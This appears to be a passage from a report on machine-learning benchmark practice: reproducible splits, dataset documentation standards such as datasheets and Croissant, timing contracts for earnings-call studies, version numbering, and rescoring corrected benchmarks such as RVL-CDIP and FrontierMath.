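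A hash can also assign each group to a side of the split. Roth used a hash of each dataset's name and source to place it in one of two halves of the study. A benchmark builder could do the same with company numbers, for example by putting a company in the test set if the hash of its number leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 10. This would put about a fifth of the companies in the test set and keep each company on the same side when the builder adds calls in a later release.

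The builder should publish the split as a list that gives each example's identifier, its group, which part of the split it is in and a hash of its content, along with a hash of the whole list. If the builder publishes only an instruction such as "a random 80/20 split", another team will draw different examples. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a benchmark of mathematics problems taken from papers on wireless communication, publishes a fixed split that groups problems by paper.

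### Documentation, and whether anyone completes it

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, lists of questions about why and how a dataset was built, what it contains, which uses suit it and who maintains it. The answers are prose, which programs can't easily check or compare. Croissant, a newer format, stores similar information in a file that programs can read. Its core fields describe the files, columns and license, and additional "Responsible AI" fields cover details such as how the data were collected and labeled.

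Dataset builders often leave out the details that would reveal timing errors. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) examined the papers behind 602 datasets, most chosen because they are downloaded often. On average, a paper contained the information for 19.2 of Croissant's 30 metadata fields. More than 99% gave the dataset's name and creator, and more than 90% discussed its limitations, but fewer than 25% stated when the data were collected or explained how missing data were treated.

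A language model extracted most of these answers, and volunteers checked them for only 102 papers, so the individual percentages are approximate. A field also counted as missing if the information appeared only on the dataset's web page.

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) compared sites that host datasets and found that builders usually supplied information if the site had a field for it and almost never otherwise. Almost none of the datasets came with a list of uses that their builders advised against.

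According to *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), the datasets track at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, encouraged datasheets when it began in 2021, required a license from 2022, and later required a Croissant metadata file. The main language-processing conferences encourage datasheets but don't require them.

The requirement to provide a Croissant file has largely worked. *Croissant Baker* (2026) found retrievable files for 426 of the 497 papers that the NeurIPS track accepted in 2025, and for 423 of the 425 that had a public address for a dataset. The main hosting sites generate the core fields automatically, so this result is less impressive than it seems.

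The sites don't generate the Responsible AI fields. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, announced that all dataset submissions must now include them. The NeurIPS guidelines require eight entries, including limitations, biases, source datasets, and the steps of collection, labeling and cleaning. The organizers may reject a paper without review if its metadata file is invalid. An earlier version of the guidelines listed 20 fields, including separate ones for the collection period and a maintenance plan. The final version asks for the collection period within a longer entry and omits the maintenance plan.

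None of these fields records when each input became available or when the outcome window starts. The official checking program tests whether a file is valid and sufficiently complete and whether the data will load, so a dataset with Target's faulty label would pass. There is good evidence that people fill in the forms when required to, but little evidence so far that the forms reduce errors.

### The Availability Contract

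Ma and colleagues designed the Availability Contract, a form specifically for timing. Its nine fields are filled in here for Microsoft's call on 27 July 2021.

| Field | What it records | Entry for this call |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted claim | What the timing evidence allows researchers to conclude | A relationship between the answers and later returns, if the estimated end of the call is right |
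| Input boundary | Where the model's input ends | The end of the spoken questions and answers |
| Completion rule | How to work out when the input was complete | Listed start, 5:00 p.m., plus the length of the recording, which gives 6:00:20 p.m. |
| Allowance | Extra time for processing | 15 minutes, which gives 6:15:20 p.m. |
| Model record | The model's version, what it may already know, and when it was available | A 2025 version of Qwen3-4B with no established knowledge cut-off |
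| Inference evidence | When the model finished its work | None, since the researchers ran the model in June 2026 |
| Starting-price rule | How a time becomes a price | The end of the first five-minute trading interval that begins after 6:15:20 p.m., which is 9:35 a.m. on 28 July |
| End point | Where the outcome window ends | The closing price on 28 July |
| Sample rule | Which calls the study includes | Those with a usable start time, a recording, tone scores and complete prices |

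An Availability Card summarizes these entries for a whole study and also covers the price data and statistical methods. On their card, Ma and colleagues state that nobody has independently confirmed the time zone of their price file or how its prices were adjusted. Readers would be unlikely to discover this from the results.

The evidence in the form determines which of four claims a study can make:

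- If the outcome window may overlap the event, the study can report only an association with the event as a whole.
- If the window opens after an estimated completion time, the study can report an association that depends on that estimate. This is the level that Ma and colleagues claim for their own study.
- If researchers observed when the input was complete, or have a safe upper limit for that time, and the window opens later, they can say that the model predicts what happens after the input.
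- To claim that someone could have traded on the forecast, they must also know or safely bound when the model was available, when it finished and when the trade went through, and they must subtract costs.

The form would need few changes for other fields. In a hospital benchmark, the input boundary might be the last laboratory result reported before noon, and the outcome window might run from noon to the end of the next day. Ma and colleagues presented the contract in November 2026, so it is too early to know whether other teams will use it or whether it prevents mistakes.

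### Version numbers and corrections

Even a careful builder will publish some errors, and after a correction, readers need to know which version each score used. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting harmful add-ons for AI agents, keeps the version used in its paper unchanged. If its maintainers correct a label, they must issue a new release and regenerate the affected hashes, splits and scores. Adding a model to the results does not require a new release. Each published result should list the release, the test procedure, the form of the model's input, the model's settings and the metrics.

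*WirelessMathBench-XL* uses three-part version numbers and publishes a list of errors. Its maintainers have committed to at least three years of support. They plan to raise the middle number for new rounds of labeling and only the last number for corrections. In software, a change in the last number usually means that users can upgrade without noticing a difference, but corrected labels in a benchmark can change which model ranks first. Raising the first or middle number for any change to the labels or the split would warn readers not to compare scores from different versions directly.

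Published scores, like datasets, need to be checkable and correctable. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared collection of evaluation results, proposes that nobody should edit a record after it is accepted. A correction becomes a new record linked to the old one, and a retracted record stays in place with a warning and a reason, so that earlier analyses remain reproducible. No dispute in the collection has tested these rules yet.

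### Rescoring and retraining

If a researcher has stored a model's answer to every test item, rescoring it on corrected labels takes almost no computing. For RVL-CDIP, a file with 40,000 predictions would be about a megabyte. Larson and Leach found that only five of 34 papers had a trained classifier, released by their authors, that others could run on the corrected pages. For 26 papers, including the three with the highest scores, no classifier was available from anyone. Larson and Leach ask researchers who can't release a model to publish its prediction for each page, preferably with its confidence.

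Rescoring isn't enough if the training labels were also wrong, because the model learned from them. The table shows how a benchmark can present old and new results together. The original scores cover all 40,000 test pages of RVL-CDIP, and the other two columns cover the 36,446 pages with a single agreed category.

| Model | Original labels | Same model, corrected labels | Retrained and scored on corrected labels |
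|---|---|---|---|
| Donut | 95.2% | 94.9% | No retrained version |
| LayoutLMv3 | 94.8% | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| Linear classifier on text and image features | 93.1% | 94.8% | 97.1% |
| BERT | 92.3% | 93.1% | 95.7% |

Publishing both the retrained and the rescored results is useful because Donut, which leads in the other two columns, has no retrained score, and the rescored results don't show how much LayoutLMv3 gains from better training data. Adding a column of scores on the same 36,446 pages with their original labels would separate the effect of correcting the labels from the effect of dropping difficult pages.

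Bean and colleagues similarly recommend that anyone who modifies an existing benchmark explain the changes and compare models' performance on the old and new versions. They classify 7.7% of the benchmarks they reviewed as improved versions of older ones.

Rescoring is easiest for organizations that run the tests themselves. Hugging Face, for example, fixed the program that checked mathematical answers on its public ranking of language models, then re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted (*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, 2025).

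### Whether users move to the new version

On 11 May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice about FrontierMath, the research group Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI said it would publish new scores after people had checked the flags. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the version released a month later corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. The list of changes gives the counts for each part of the benchmark, and the old version remains available.

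In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If all 19 errors caused correct solutions to be marked wrong, a model that solved the other 31 problems would have scored only 62% on the old version.

Epoch AI could easily move users to the new version because most of the problems are private and it runs its own evaluations, so it can decide which version its rankings use. When a dataset is public, anyone can keep using an old copy or publish a different correction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used versions of miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems for programs that write proofs. The versions differ in their splits and corrections, and papers often don't say which one they used. Comparing scores from different papers is therefore unreliable, particularly since the audit found that defects could raise or lower a program's score.

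Publishing an error rate may not change what researchers do. The RVL-CDIP auditors published their first estimate of the dataset's error rate in 2023, but the highest score on the original labels came out in 2024. The auditors didn't release a complete set of corrected labels until October 2026, so it is too early to tell how many researchers will adopt it.

### Costs and replies

Every correction makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. Larson and Leach advise against abandoning RVL-CDIP before a replacement exists, because a shared but flawed measure allows at least rough comparisons. They recommend using the corrected version and also testing models on documents from other sources. Reporting both old and new scores for a transition period preserves most comparability, but only if researchers have kept their predictions.

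Stricter rules about timing also shrink a dataset. Ma and colleagues started with 2,094 earnings calls and kept 552. Requiring a usable start time removed 1,339 calls, requiring a recording removed another 86, and requiring complete five-minute prices removed the last 117, which all came from five companies. The remaining calls are no longer typical, so a team that studied only those could mistake a pattern among large companies for a general one. The paper should therefore report how many calls each requirement removed and how the remaining calls differ from the removed ones.

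If only the date of a call is known, the outcome window can open at the next trading day's closing price, by which time the call has certainly ended. This rule keeps more calls because it needs neither a start time nor five-minute prices, but it misses the first hours after the call, when most of any remaining price reaction probably occurs. A builder could publish both a large dataset with the later start and a smaller one with exact times.

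Auditing old labels takes the most work. Seven volunteers spent about two years reviewing RVL-CDIP's 400,000 pages. Larson and Leach conclude that most benchmarks are unlikely to get such a review, and that checking labels while building a dataset takes far less effort.

They also point out that a successor could be much smaller. If two models are right on about 95% of pages, a test set of about 4,000 pages is enough to detect a difference of one percentage point between them. At the volunteers' pace, reviewing that many pages would take about a week. Detecting a difference of 0.19 points, the published gain between two versions of LayoutLM, would take roughly 100,000 pages if each model had its own test pages. Testing both models on the same pages would take fewer, because the models make many of the same mistakes. Developers who care about such small differences need a large and very clean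 test set, but most comparisons don't require one.

Documentation takes time as well. Arda and colleagues cite a survey in which 16% of authors with papers in the 2025 NeurIPS track reported difficulties with submission, mainly with hosting their data or creating Croissant files. Language models can draft these files. In the human check of 102 papers, raters judged the model's entry fully correct 83% of the time. The models did worst on long entries that combine information from several parts of a paper, such as how the builders cleaned the data. A model also can't recover a release time or a label rule that the builders never wrote down.
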